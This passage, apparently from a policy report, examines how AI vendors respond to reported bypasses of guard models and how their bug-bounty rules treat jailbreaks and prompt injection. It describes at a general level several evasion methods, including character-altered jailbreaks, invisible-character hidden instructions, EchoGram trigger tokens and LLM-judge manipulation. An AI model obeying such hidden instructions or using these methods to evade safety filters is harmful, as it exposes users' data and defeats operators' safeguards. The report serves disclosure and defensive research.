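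Microsoft was more open about Skeleton Key than about Mindgard's findings. It named the affected models, said when it had tested them and described which layers of its own products it had changed. Being open was also easier this time, because most of the affected models belonged to other companies and Microsoft sold part of the fix. It published no figures on how often Prompt Shields caught Skeleton Key, so customers had to trust that the fix worked, much as they have to trust the security companies that report bypasses.

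Weeks after Microsoft finished its Skeleton Key tests, Mindgard told the company that a jailbreak could get past Prompt Shields if its characters were slightly changed. A filter that recognises Skeleton Key in ordinary spelling might well have missed an altered version that the LLM could still read. Neither Microsoft nor Mindgard reports testing this. Microsoft's advice to use several layers of defence partly addresses the problem, because an output filter or abuse monitoring could catch what Prompt Shields missed.

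### Trendyol's report to Google

Trendyol sent Google a report about instructions hidden in invisible characters, and Google closed it as a duplicate. The only source for this is one sentence in Cyber Security News, which does not give a date, include a statement from Google or name the affected product. The student post from Claremont Graduate University shows that Trendyol's findings were public by July 13, 2025, but it does not mention Google. The report was probably about Gemini, the company's LLM, rather than one of Google's guard products.

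A vendor closes a report as a duplicate when it believes somebody has already reported the same problem, so Google thought it knew about the issue before Trendyol wrote. We can't tell from the closure whether Google had accepted the earlier report as a vulnerability, how old that report was, or whether anyone was working on a fix. Google could also have matched the reports wrongly, since two reports can both involve invisible characters but concern different products or need different fixes. Trendyol may have had no way to check, because the later reporter usually can't read the earlier report.

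Other researchers' experience suggests that the earlier report may not have led to a fix. *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, says that Gemini models reliably follow instructions written in hidden characters. It also says that Google first received a report of this more than a year earlier and had not mitigated it in the model or the API, so the weakness also affected Jules, Google's coding agent.

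In October 2025 Google rejected a similar report from FireTail, a cybersecurity company. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering", that is, in deceiving the user. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* gives the same account, though both articles probably rely on FireTail for Google's reply. If Google had taken the same view of the earlier report that Trendyol's duplicated, "duplicate" would in practice have meant that Google had already decided not to act.

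Google's reasoning is not very convincing when Gemini acts as an agent. The Jules post describes instructions planted in a public bug report, which the agent could follow by running commands. This attack does not require deceiving the user. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude all resisted hidden characters in FireTail's tests, so vendors seem able to reduce the problem.

### Model Armor and ShieldGemma

There appears to be no public record of outside researchers reporting a Model Armor bypass to Google. But there is good evidence that a determined attacker can get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attacks that adapt to each defence. One attack was an automated search that used the guard's verdicts and scores to improve each new attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about as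 often against Meta's Prompt Guard and a detector from the startup Protect AI.

The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and feedback from the guard, and an ordinary criminal might have neither. They also think such detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But the researchers' successful inputs often looked like routine workplace instructions. A guard cannot flag these without also blocking a lot of legitimate text, so Google could not easily fix the problem by adding a rule.

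The paper is an unusual disclosure case because some of the researchers worked for the vendor. Six of the fourteen authors were at Google DeepMind, including the one who ran the search attacks. The paper reports that the researchers told the companies whose services they used in a related human red-teaming competition about the competition's purpose and scope, but it does not describe a vulnerability report to Google Cloud, which runs Model Armor. Some people at Google knew about the result, but it is less clear whether the Model Armor team learned of it before publication, or whether it influenced the retrained filter that Google released in May 2026, seven months after the paper.

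The lack of public reports is poor evidence that Model Armor is robust. Customers' complaints about missed attacks go to Google's support desk and normally stay private. Reports that Google closes as duplicates or declines to treat as security bugs may not become public unless the reporter writes about them, and Trendyol's report is known only from one sentence in the trade press. Outside researchers may also have tested Model Armor less than Prompt Guard, because testing it requires an account and costs money.

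Researchers can test ShieldGemma, Google's family of open-weight guard models, the same way as Prompt Guard. It is unclear whether anyone has reported a bypass of it to Google. A researcher could publish a bypass without contacting the company, so even a complete list of the reports Google received might miss most of the known weaknesses.

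## Case reports: startups, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and the interests of those who report

Mindgard's 2025 study with Lancaster University tested guard models from NVIDIA and two startups, Protect AI and Vijil, as well as those from Microsoft and Meta. Mindgard contacted the makers before the paper came out in April. According to Hackett and colleagues, the disclosures ran from February 2024 to April 2025, all the parties agreed to publication, and the process was smooth. That description is not very informative, because the process would also be smooth if a vendor raised no objection and changed nothing.

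### Protect AI and Vijil

Of the two startups, Protect AI had put two open-weight classifiers on Hugging Face and Vijil had put one. Mindgard got past them with the methods it had used on Microsoft's filters. *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2025) says that Mindgard reported the bypass to Protect AI on March 12, 2025, and published on March 31. Mindgard's *Vijil Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2025) gives March 14 for the report and March 28 for publication. Neither advisory records an acknowledgement, a severity rating or a fix.

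The startups probably replied in some form, since they agreed to the paper's publication. Their replies may have come after the advisories, or Mindgard may have left them out. The agreement could have been a single line in an email, and it would not show that anyone at Protect AI or Vijil had reproduced the bypass, let alone started work on a new model.

Mindgard gave the startups much less time than its current policy allows for vendors that don't respond. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days. Mindgard treats a vendor as unresponsive, and moves towards publication, only after at least three attempts to reach it over 30 days or more. It published after 19 days in Protect AI's case, 14 in Vijil's and two in Meta's. However, the policy is undated and may be newer than these reports, and the vendors may have answered or agreed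 to early publication.

A longer embargo might have helped other companies too. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* found that an attacker can study an open-weight guard offline, learn which words most affect its classifications, and use that ranking to improve attacks on a hosted guard. The researchers used one of Protect AI's models to improve attacks on Microsoft's Prompt Shields. A weakness in a startup's free classifier therefore mattered somewhat to Microsoft's customers. But Protect AI could not have prevented this kind of study by fixing the reported bypass, because the model's files were already public.

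The AVID database, which also lists Mindgard's report on Microsoft's text filter, later added the Protect AI report. AVID's *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2026) repeats Mindgard's summary word for word and credits Hackett, Birch and Mindgard. The entry makes the report easier to find and cite, but it isn't independent confirmation.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's guard, NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, combines an embedding model, which turns a prompt into a list of numbers, with a random forest, which uses those numbers to classify the prompt as a jailbreak or not. A random forest combines the votes of many simple decision trees. NVIDIA trained the forest on the output of an existing embedding model. Retraining the forest on altered prompts would take fairly little effort. But if the embedding model itself represents altered text poorly, NVIDIA might have to clean up the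 text first or choose another embedding model.

AVID's *Nvidia NemoGuard Jailbreak Detect Guardrail Evasion* (2026) describes the bypass in the same terms as the entry on Protect AI. NVIDIA's pages leave it unclear whether the company acted on it. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, the page for the hosted version, shows an update on July 2, 2025, about three months after the paper. That could mean a retrained model or only an edit to the page's text. In June 2026 the page still described the model as "industry leading" and ready for commercial use.

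NVIDIA also distributes the guard as a container, a package that customers download and run themselves. In September 2025 NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, the catalogue page for the container, carried an end-of-support notice that gave no reason and recommended "artifacts that are up to date and supported". It seems unlikely that NVIDIA was withdrawing the guard because of the problems Mindgard reported, since it was still offering the same model elsewhere nine months later, and by September 2026 it no longer displayed the notice at the top of the container's page. The notice may have concerned one release of the container, or NVIDIA may have resumed support, but neither would be evidence that NVIDIA fixed the guard.

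Mindgard has since reported many more flaws to NVIDIA, but of a different kind. On November 24, 2026, Mindgard's *Disclosures* listed 156 vulnerabilities reported to 24 vendors, who had accepted 132 and patched 98. The entries at the top of the list are ordinary software flaws, such as memory errors and missing authentication, and six of them are in NVIDIA's TensorRT software. Mindgard gives the titles of these six and marks them "Upcoming", apparently withholding the details while NVIDIA works on them.

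Those totals shouldn't be read as a fix rate for guard models, because the count starts in mid-2025, after the reports on Protect AI, Vijil and Meta, and most or all of it may concern ordinary software. The page does show that Mindgard can record whether a vendor accepted a report and fixed the flaw. The same two facts would be very useful for the guard models Mindgard bypassed in 2025.

### HiddenLayer and OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit

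On October 6, 2025, OpenAI released Guardrails, an open-source safety layer for developers who build agents with its AgentKit tools. Guardrails relies partly on LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to act as guard models. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, bypassed these judges within weeks.

Hackread's *OpenAI’s Guardrails Can Be Bypassed by Simple Prompt Injection Attack* reports that HiddenLayer's researchers manipulated a judge's confidence score to pass a prompt it had first flagged as a jailbreak with 95% confidence. They also got hidden instructions past the toolkit through a tool call, in which an agent uses outside software, and this could have exposed a user's confidential data. HiddenLayer blamed the design, because if the same kind of model both answers the user and checks the answer, an input that fools one may well fool the other.

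OpenAI could have rewritten the judges' instructions or advised developers to use a different model as the judge, but retraining a small classifier would not have solved that problem. Developers would have had to apply either change to the copies in their own applications. Hackread does not describe a test with a different judge, so it is unclear how much of the weakness came from using the same model twice. The same trick might have worked on a judge from another company.

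Hackread does not say whether HiddenLayer told OpenAI beforehand, and it includes no comment from OpenAI. Since the toolkit was only weeks old, any notice must have been short. The case is therefore nearly useless as evidence of how OpenAI handles bypass reports, because HiddenLayer may never have sent one.

### EchoGram

HiddenLayer's next publication, *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), covers several guards. It describes how to find short, often meaningless pieces of text that change a guard's verdict when an attacker adds them to a prompt. The protected LLM mostly ignores the added text and follows the rest of the prompt. The method can also make a guard flag harmless text, which an attacker could use to overwhelm a security team with false alarms.

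Schulz and Yeung demonstrate the technique on two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3Guard, an unnamed commercial classifier, and an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier. They also produce false alarms in an unnamed open-source classifier. In their post, they do not mention notifying any of the makers. HiddenLayer devised the technique in early 2025 and published it on November 13, so it probably had time to notify them. Withholding the commercial vendor's name gives that vendor's customers some protection and may mean that HiddenLayer and the vendor were in contact, but it also means that readers cannot ask the vendor what it did.

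HiddenLayer deserves some credit for including its own product, which few companies that report bypasses have done. But it named an older version, which was the least damaging one to admit to. Schulz and Yeung do not say whether the current version resists the technique, when HiddenLayer changed it, or whether any customers still run the old one. As the vendor, HiddenLayer could have answered these questions. It disclosed the weakness publicly, which Microsoft did not do with Mindgard's findings, but it gave no more detail than Microsoft about the fix.

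The post also claims more than it demonstrates. It says that EchoGram can turn the mechanisms "defending models like GPT-4, Claude, and Gemini" against themselves. Its only demonstration with an OpenAI model uses GPT-4o as the protected LLM, to show that the LLM still follows an altered prompt. That result is useful, but it is not evidence that the guards OpenAI, Anthropic or Google run in front of their own models would fail. They might, since Schulz and Yeung argue that companies train many guards on similar public data, but Schulz and Yeung did not report testing those guards.

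The press coverage went further still. The summary of Hackread's *EchoGram Flaw Bypasses Guardrails in Major LLMs* named GPT-5.1, a model that the HiddenLayer post does not mention. The article also reported HiddenLayer's estimate that developers had about three months before attackers could copy the method, but did not explain the basis for that figure. Alibaba, the unnamed vendor and HiddenLayer were the makers with the clearest reason to act, but a reader of the article would reasonably have thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a flaw to fix.

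### Researchers who told everyone, and one who told nobody

A report from October 2026 is a better test of how vendors respond, because they reportedly knew about the bypass. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) shows that an attacker can imitate the format of a guard's input so that the guard judges a harmless passage instead of the harmful one. Kanwat, an independent researcher, reports notifying the vendors of five guards before releasing the paper, including OpenAI, which makes gpt-oss-safeguard. None had replied by the time of release. The paper also tests ShieldGemma, so Google was probably among those notified.

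The silence of five vendors looks bad, though some may still have been assessing the report when the paper came out. An unaffiliated researcher may also find it harder to get a reply than a known security company does. Kanwat offered more help than most people who report bypasses, publishing the code, the test results and a retrained version of one of the guards. However, Kanwat reports that an attacker who can repeatedly query the retrained guard's score still beats it on 47 of 50 test items, so a vendor could not have fixed the problem simply by adopting the new version.

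OpenAI did respond when researchers sent it a transcript of a successful attack on GPT-5.5. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) says that the company's support staff thanked the researchers and passed their findings to the responsible teams. This was only an acknowledgement, and the report concerned the LLM itself rather than a guard. To report similar problems in Claude, the researchers wrote to individual scientists whose addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers.

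Some researchers decide that they have nothing to report. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes jailbreaking LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying any of the companies, on the grounds that the general approach was already public and the work revealed no new technical flaw. The paper withholds the exact prompts. This is defensible, since the companies would have learned little. HiddenLayer could perhaps say the same about OpenAI's toolkit, because people already knew that LLM judges could be fooled. The argument is much harder to make for EchoGram, which HiddenLayer called a "groundbreaking attack technique".

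### What the reporters sell

Most of the companies that publish guard bypasses sell products or services that the bypasses help advertise. HiddenLayer makes its own guard models, so when it reports a failure in OpenAI's free toolkit, it is reporting on a rival product. Mindgard sells security testing. Its advisories on Protect AI and Vijil are a few sentences long, and the Protect AI page ends with an invitation to book a demo. Mindgard says on its disclosures page that the flaws it reports feed a "proprietary knowledge base" behind its product.

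On May 28, 2026, Mindgard launched GuardBuster, a service that tests customers' guardrails. In the press release, Mindgard says its research confirms "major blind spots" in guardrails. Two of the methods listed there, character-level and machine-learning evasion, are those of the 2025 paper. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor at Lancaster, is one of the paper's five authors, four of whom had Mindgard affiliations. The paper appeared a year before the product, so it is unlikely to have been written to promote it, but Mindgard benefits when people believe the paper's conclusion.

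Mindgard and HiddenLayer benefit from slightly different conclusions. Mindgard, which sells testing, does best if every guard can fail and customers keep using them anyway, and it describes itself as "the complement to any guardrail". HiddenLayer, which sells guards, needs customers to believe that guards can work and that other companies' guards have problems. Its post on EchoGram ends by recommending continuous testing and adaptive defences, and offers the company's own work as an example. Both companies may still be right, because their incentives are a reason to check their claims but only weak evidence that the claims are false.

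Incentives probably affect which bypasses the public hears about more than whether those bypasses are real. A company that tries and fails to bypass a guard has little reason to write about it. If twenty teams attack a guard and one succeeds, the public record contains one success and no failures, so nobody can use these reports to estimate how often attacks work or to rank vendors. Well-known names also attract more readers, which may partly explain why Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear so often. Mindgard benefited from a well-known target when it presented its findings on Microsoft's guards in a poster nominated for an award at NVIDIA's 2025 conference.

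New products attract commercial reporters for the same reason. Robust Intelligence published its bypass of Prompt Guard within a week of the release, and HiddenLayer bypassed OpenAI's toolkit within weeks. A bypass of a two-year-old classifier may put more users at risk, but it gets less publicity. Commercial reporters also have little reason to check six months later whether the vendor has fixed the problem.

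Commercial interests also seem to affect how severe a bypass sounds. Mindgard used the same sentence in its advisories on Meta, Protect AI, Vijil and NVIDIA, claiming that an attacker could "fully evade, or greatly degrade" the classifier. In the paper's results, however, most kinds of character change got past Vijil's guard almost every time, while nine of eleven got past Protect AI's newer model less than a fifth of the time. The claim is still true of Protect AI, because the other two kinds always worked and changes to words often did, but it doesn't help a customer choose between the two guards. Mindgard also calls the classifiers "heavily used" in each advisory, without giving any figures.

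HiddenLayer promotes its work in a similar way. Its newsroom features Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025), about an earlier jailbreak. The article's text says "nearly every" rather than "every". Journalists wrote the headline and the text, but HiddenLayer chose to feature the article.

### Whether it matters who found the bypass

Commercial researchers can reply that anyone can check a published method. If an altered prompt gets past Vijil's classifier, it does so regardless of who wrote the paper or what they sell. Hackett and colleagues used public data and attack tools and stated the limits of their study, and anyone can download most of the guards they tested. This reply is strong and has held up fairly well in practice.

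People with different interests have reached similar results, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss the whole literature as marketing. Nasr and colleagues, some at Google DeepMind, also got past a Protect AI detector. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for LLM applications, summarises a separate study that found NVIDIA's, Meta's and Protect AI's guards weak against simple disguises. Microsoft acknowledged Mindgard's findings on its text filter, although it had an interest in disputing them. Kanwat and the retailer Trendyol also found bypasses, and neither had guard products to sell.

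The reply is weaker for products that outsiders cannot obtain. Nobody can rerun EchoGram on an unnamed commercial classifier, or on an old version of HiddenLayer's product that the company does not distribute. The short advisories from March 2025 name no technique, so readers who wanted to check them had to wait for the paper in April. Even a successful check shows only that the published bypass works. It does not reveal unpublished failed attempts or show that the bypass is as serious as the press release suggests.

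Mindgard draws the broader lesson that putting a guard in front of an LLM "does not remove the need for deeper, system level security thinking". Meta said much the same about its own guards, and the lesson is probably correct. But it is a judgement about system design, which rerunning the paper's attacks cannot settle. A customer could accept every number in the paper and still reasonably conclude that a cheap, imperfect filter is worth having.

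Researchers' accounts of how vendors replied are the hardest part of these reports to check because the emails are private, whereas an outsider can test an old model file in an afternoon.

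## What vendors' written policies say about bypasses

Vendors publish their disclosure policies, so researchers can read them before filing a report and complain if a vendor ignores them. Few of these policies mention guard models, so whether a bypass qualifies usually depends on rules that vendors wrote for chatbots, and sometimes on how the researcher labels the flaw.

### The Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors

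The best evidence on these policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 companies that build AI products. Because many firms that advertise AI barely use it, the researchers took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine product categories. They presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference on computer security.

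To find each company's policy, the researchers searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web, and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites list their security contacts. They found 168 documents, ranging from long bounty rules to a bare email address. They split each document into elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, then looked more closely at the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws. Two of the researchers separately coded a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of the two coded the rest. The researchers also used archived pages and changelogs to trace 205 changes to AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025.

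The study found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports and 16% accepted reports without paying, while most of the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks, although about half of those that make the underlying models did. The policies that mentioned AI were also more thorough in other ways. For example, 67% had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

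Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. "Proactive" vendors (46) tell researchers how they handle AI flaws. "Silent" vendors (115) have a policy or contact address but do not mention AI flaws. "Restrictive" vendors (103) refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel. The label "restrictive" makes the group sound more hostile than it is, since only seven of the 103 had written a refusal. The other 96 had no channel that Piao and colleagues could find.

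Policies in the proactive group also vary. Nine "active supporters", including Google, Microsoft and Meta, publish detailed rules for AI reports. Another 29, including NVIDIA, mostly add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. A vendor can therefore count as proactive while refusing to treat most attacks on its models as vulnerabilities.

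A vendor may fix a type of flaw that its policy does not mention. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does not mention AI flaws, but the company has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. A startup with a generic policy might also accept a report about its guard, although a researcher could not be sure of that beforehand.

The study did not examine guard products separately, and none of the nine Gartner categories is for security products. Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI are in the sample because of their other AI products, while small companies that mainly sell guards may be missing. So 36% is not an estimate of the share of guard vendors without a reporting channel. That share could well be lower, since a company that sells security has more reason to publish a contact address.

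### How the label can change the outcome

When a policy named a type of AI flaw, Piao and colleagues recorded whether the vendor put it in or out of scope. These are the counts for some of the types:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
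| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accept reports of flaws that would be serious in any software, such as one customer reading another's data. They also tend to accept adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model get them wrong, but they mostly reject jailbreaks.

A guard model bypass can fit more than one of these types. Suppose a researcher alters the characters in a jailbreak so that a guard labels it harmless and the LLM behind the guard still obeys it. The researcher could report this as an adversarial example, because the guard misjudged an altered input, or as a jailbreak, because the LLM produced something its safety rules forbid. Four of five policies accepted adversarial examples, but only three of eleven accepted jailbreaks. If the text reached the LLM inside somebody's email, prompt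 injection would fit as well. The same evidence could support any of these reports. "Adversarial example" best describes what went wrong in the guard, but a researcher who thinks of the work as jailbreaking may not think to use it.

The counts are too small to support a much stronger conclusion. If one of the four accepting vendors had decided the other way, the acceptance rate for adversarial examples would have fallen from 80% to 60%. Even if vendors treated the two labels alike, a gap as wide as 4 of 5 versus 3 of 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The counts may also come from different vendors, and companies that write about adversarial examples may be more welcoming in general. The published table does not show whether any single vendor would accept a bypass under one name and reject it under another.

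An analyst can also reclassify a report after reading it, and several active supporters make exceptions for excluded flaws when the researcher demonstrates real harm. The label probably matters most for reports that don't demonstrate harm, including many about guards.

### The reasons for excluding bypasses

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five mentioned poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google added that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session. Most of these reasons make good sense for a chatbot, but less for a product whose purpose is to detect the inputs that trigger these flaws.

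Skyscanner, a travel search company, excludes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". That makes sense for an LLM that writes a rude poem on request, since it followed an instruction, but not for a guard model that labels a disguised attack harmless, since detecting attacks is its only job. Even if the vendor has published an error rate, only occasional misses count as expected behaviour.

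GitHub makes a better version of this argument when it accepts some low risks "as a security/usability trade-off". Guard makers face the same trade-off, but GitHub knows what its own AI features can do, so it can judge the risk. A guard's maker usually doesn't know which applications its customers use the guard to protect. One customer may be protecting a homework helper and another an agent that can send payments, so it is hard to see how the maker could accept the risk for both without telling either.

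Demonstrated impact is the hardest requirement for a researcher to meet. Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". A guard only labels text, so bypassing it does not by itself leak anything. Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, gives the example of a customer service chatbot that can look up orders. If a prompt injection makes the chatbot reveal another customer's order, Intigriti can score the flaw on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities. Intigriti thinks harmful or misleading output does not fit that scale.

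Aim Labs could show impact with EchoLeak because Microsoft had built both the classifier and the assistant behind it. A researcher who tests a standalone guard has to build an application to attack, and the vendor can then reply that the weakness is in that application. The researcher may therefore have no way to meet a requirement to show impact, even with a complete bypass. Vendors can sensibly use impact to decide how urgent a flaw is, but it is a poor test of whether to accept a report about a standalone guard.

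Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives reasons for its policy on jailbreaks, including that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in a private browser window mostly gets text that they asked for. This reason does not apply to instructions hidden in an email or a web page, where the attacker and the user are different people. It is also fairly weak for jailbreaks against a guard, because a company such as a bank often puts a guard in front of its chatbot to protect itself from its own users. Still, Google faces a real difficulty, because it is hard to say how much harm a particular jailbreak does.

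Reports about LLMs are harder to reproduce than reports about most guards. Google says an LLM may answer the same input differently each time, so its staff cannot tell whether a report is mistaken or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. A small classifier such as Prompt Guard normally gives the same text the same score. Hosted guards are less predictable, as Donoher found with Microsoft's filter, and guards that use an LLM as the judge can vary as chatbots do. Researchers can mostly address this variation by reporting an attack success rate over many prompts.

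OpenAI says that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google thinks there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any given model. The same is probably true of guard bypasses. But vendors can close particular methods, as Meta did when it changed how Prompt Guard handles spaces, and this has some value to customers even if someone soon finds another method. Piao and colleagues expect companies will have to buy add-on products such as LLM filters because the models themselves are too complex to secure completely. A company that buys a guard for this reason gains little if the guard's maker uses the same reason to leave bypasses unfixed.

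Google has a more practical objection: it pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it finds it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Guard bypasses have this problem too, because one method of altering text can produce thousands of successful prompts. A vendor could pay once per method, but it would then have to decide whether respelling words in Turkish is a different method from respelling them in English. Some programmes do pay for classifier bypasses, so the difficulty can be overcome. It is a good reason to be careful about payment, but a vendor can still record a report and warn its customers without paying anyone.

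### Microsoft's rules

Microsoft's rules are the most detailed of the three large vendors'. Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity classification for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing reports. By June 2026, Microsoft was listing a flaw called input perturbation, in which an attacker changes an otherwise valid input so that the model produces an incorrect output. This definition fits guard bypasses almost exactly. Microsoft notes that people also call input perturbation model evasion or adversarial examples, and gives the example of an altered image that a classifier mislabels.

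Even when a report fits the definition, Microsoft's severity rating depends on what the attacker can do to somebody else. Microsoft rates input perturbation as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It lowers the rating to important if the user has to do something, such as click a link. Microsoft also lists attacks that only influence the model's output, but appears to give them no severity rating. The ratings for prompt injection are the same, so a researcher would gain nothing by relabeling a report from one category to the other.

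Microsoft's older guidance put less weight on the consequences of a bypass. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's bug bar, the criteria its staff use to triage flaws. They count "causing a malicious example to go undetected" as adversarial perturbation, and they accept that such an attack may damage only the model's ability to classify. They also include flooding administrators with false alarms to overwhelm them, which HiddenLayer later presented as a possible use of EchoGram.

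Microsoft still seems to regard evasion as a security matter. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), its AI red team lists model evasion among security attacks and puts harmful content in a separate category. But Microsoft lacks a severity level for evasion that has no further consequence. Mindgard's 2024 case on Microsoft's text filter and Prompt Shields closed with a moderate rating, but the current classification has no moderate level for input perturbation. Unless Microsoft used its discretion, the same findings might get no rating today.

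The text filter is especially hard to place under Microsoft's policy. Microsoft handles harmful content separately, marking it in or out of scope without a severity rating, and its categories cover only AI-generated content. But customers also use the filter to screen what people write, such as the forum posts in Mindgard's test. If the filter misses a person's hateful post, that post is not AI-generated, and the miss does not give an attacker anyone's data.

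Microsoft's bounty rules follow the same approach. In May 2026, its *Copilot Bounty Program* offered $250 to $30,000 for flaws in its consumer assistant. The most it normally paid for input perturbation or prompt injection was $8,000, for a critical flaw with a high-quality report. A moderate-severity flaw of this kind earned $250 to $1,000, and a low-severity one earned nothing. The program excluded prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. It also excluded harmful content, though researchers could report this through the same portal by choosing "AI derived harm". Microsoft applied the same prompt injection exclusion in a month-long bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event.

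Under another exclusion in the Copilot rules, Microsoft may decline to pay for types of flaw "for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". It is reasonable not to pay repeatedly for a problem that engineers are already working on. But Microsoft is more or less always working on defences against prompt injection, so a broad reading of the exclusion could cover almost any bypass. Microsoft may not apply it that broadly, since it promises to review each report individually.

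These rules are for Copilot, and a researcher who bypasses Prompt Shields as a standalone service has less guidance. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*, Microsoft now pays for critical vulnerabilities in products without a bounty programme of their own. A bypass of a standalone guard is unlikely to count as critical, so it probably wouldn't earn a bounty. It meets Microsoft's definition of a flaw, but Microsoft has not committed itself to fixing it.

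In its security guidance for customers, by contrast, Microsoft names direct and indirect prompt injection as common threats to AI applications and recommends several layers of content filtering as one of the controls. When Prompt Shields blocks a jailbreak attempt, the customer can receive a security alert that Microsoft rates as medium severity. Customers use an alert's severity to decide what to investigate, while engineers use a flaw's severity to decide what to repair. Even so, it is odd that Microsoft rates a blocked attack as medium severity when it may not rate a successful one at all.

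The position seems unlikely to change soon. In May 2026, as AI tools were helping people find many more software flaws, Microsoft (2026) said it was not changing its bug bar or its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix. It would still base severity on "real-world impact and exploitability".

### Google's rules

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", although the company still encourages people to report them.

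"Content-related" is a strange description of some prompt injections, since instructions hidden in an email may contain nothing offensive and still make an agent forward private files. Google seems to pay for such attacks when the consequences are serious enough. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, a short news summary, lists unauthorised actions by an AI product and theft of sensitive data among the categories in scope. A researcher who used a prompt injection to steal data would then be paid for the theft, and the bypass would be part of the explanation. Microsoft's position is similar in practice but more clearly stated.

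Until October 2025, Google handled AI reports under its programme for product abuse. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google security managers as acknowledging that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". Google then moved AI reports to a separate programme, which its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* presents as clearer. The new rules are clearer at least about jailbreaks, which they explicitly exclude.

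At the end of the first year of its AI rewards, Google said that researchers kept asking it to include jailbreaks, and that it planned to give some researchers grants to study excluded types of flaw and work out how to classify them. About a year later, its new programme still excluded jailbreaks. In the first year of rewards, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to change something, which Google says is similar to the rate across its reward programmes. Since most reports that Google invited led to no change, a researcher can't infer much from one closed report.

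Google (2023) also excluded issues it already knew about, and a 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contains the same exclusion. Google presumably applied this rule to Trendyol's duplicate report. The rule saves the company from paying twice, but it leaves researchers with little financial reason to tell the company that an old bypass still works.

Model Armor is part of Google Cloud and comes under a different programme. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover, in principle, any Google Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Model Armor seems to be included, since it screens customers' prompts. If a flaw in Model Armor let one customer read another's prompts, Google would very probably pay for the report. But Google would probably treat a prompt that Model Armor merely fails to flag as a problem with detection quality and pay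 nothing, because it excludes jailbreaks from its AI programme and sends Model Armor customers with missed attacks to its support desk. How Google would treat a bypass of ShieldGemma is even less clear, because ShieldGemma is a downloadable model and handles no user data on Google's servers.

### Meta's rules

Meta is the hardest of the three to assess. Piao and colleagues count it among the active supporters and say that, like Microsoft and Amazon, it gives a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples. They also quote Meta as excluding problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", but a bypass of Prompt Guard should be easy to reproduce because the classifier can be downloaded. On this evidence, a well-documented bypass might qualify for a bounty.

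The one known decision suggests otherwise, since Meta paid nothing for Trendyol's report on LlamaFirewall. Meta may have found the evidence too weak, or it may exclude its free security tools from the bounty. The second explanation would matter much more to other researchers, because more evidence wouldn't help them. Meta probably doesn't pay a bounty for a bypass alone either, but this is a guess based on one case and a few quoted phrases.

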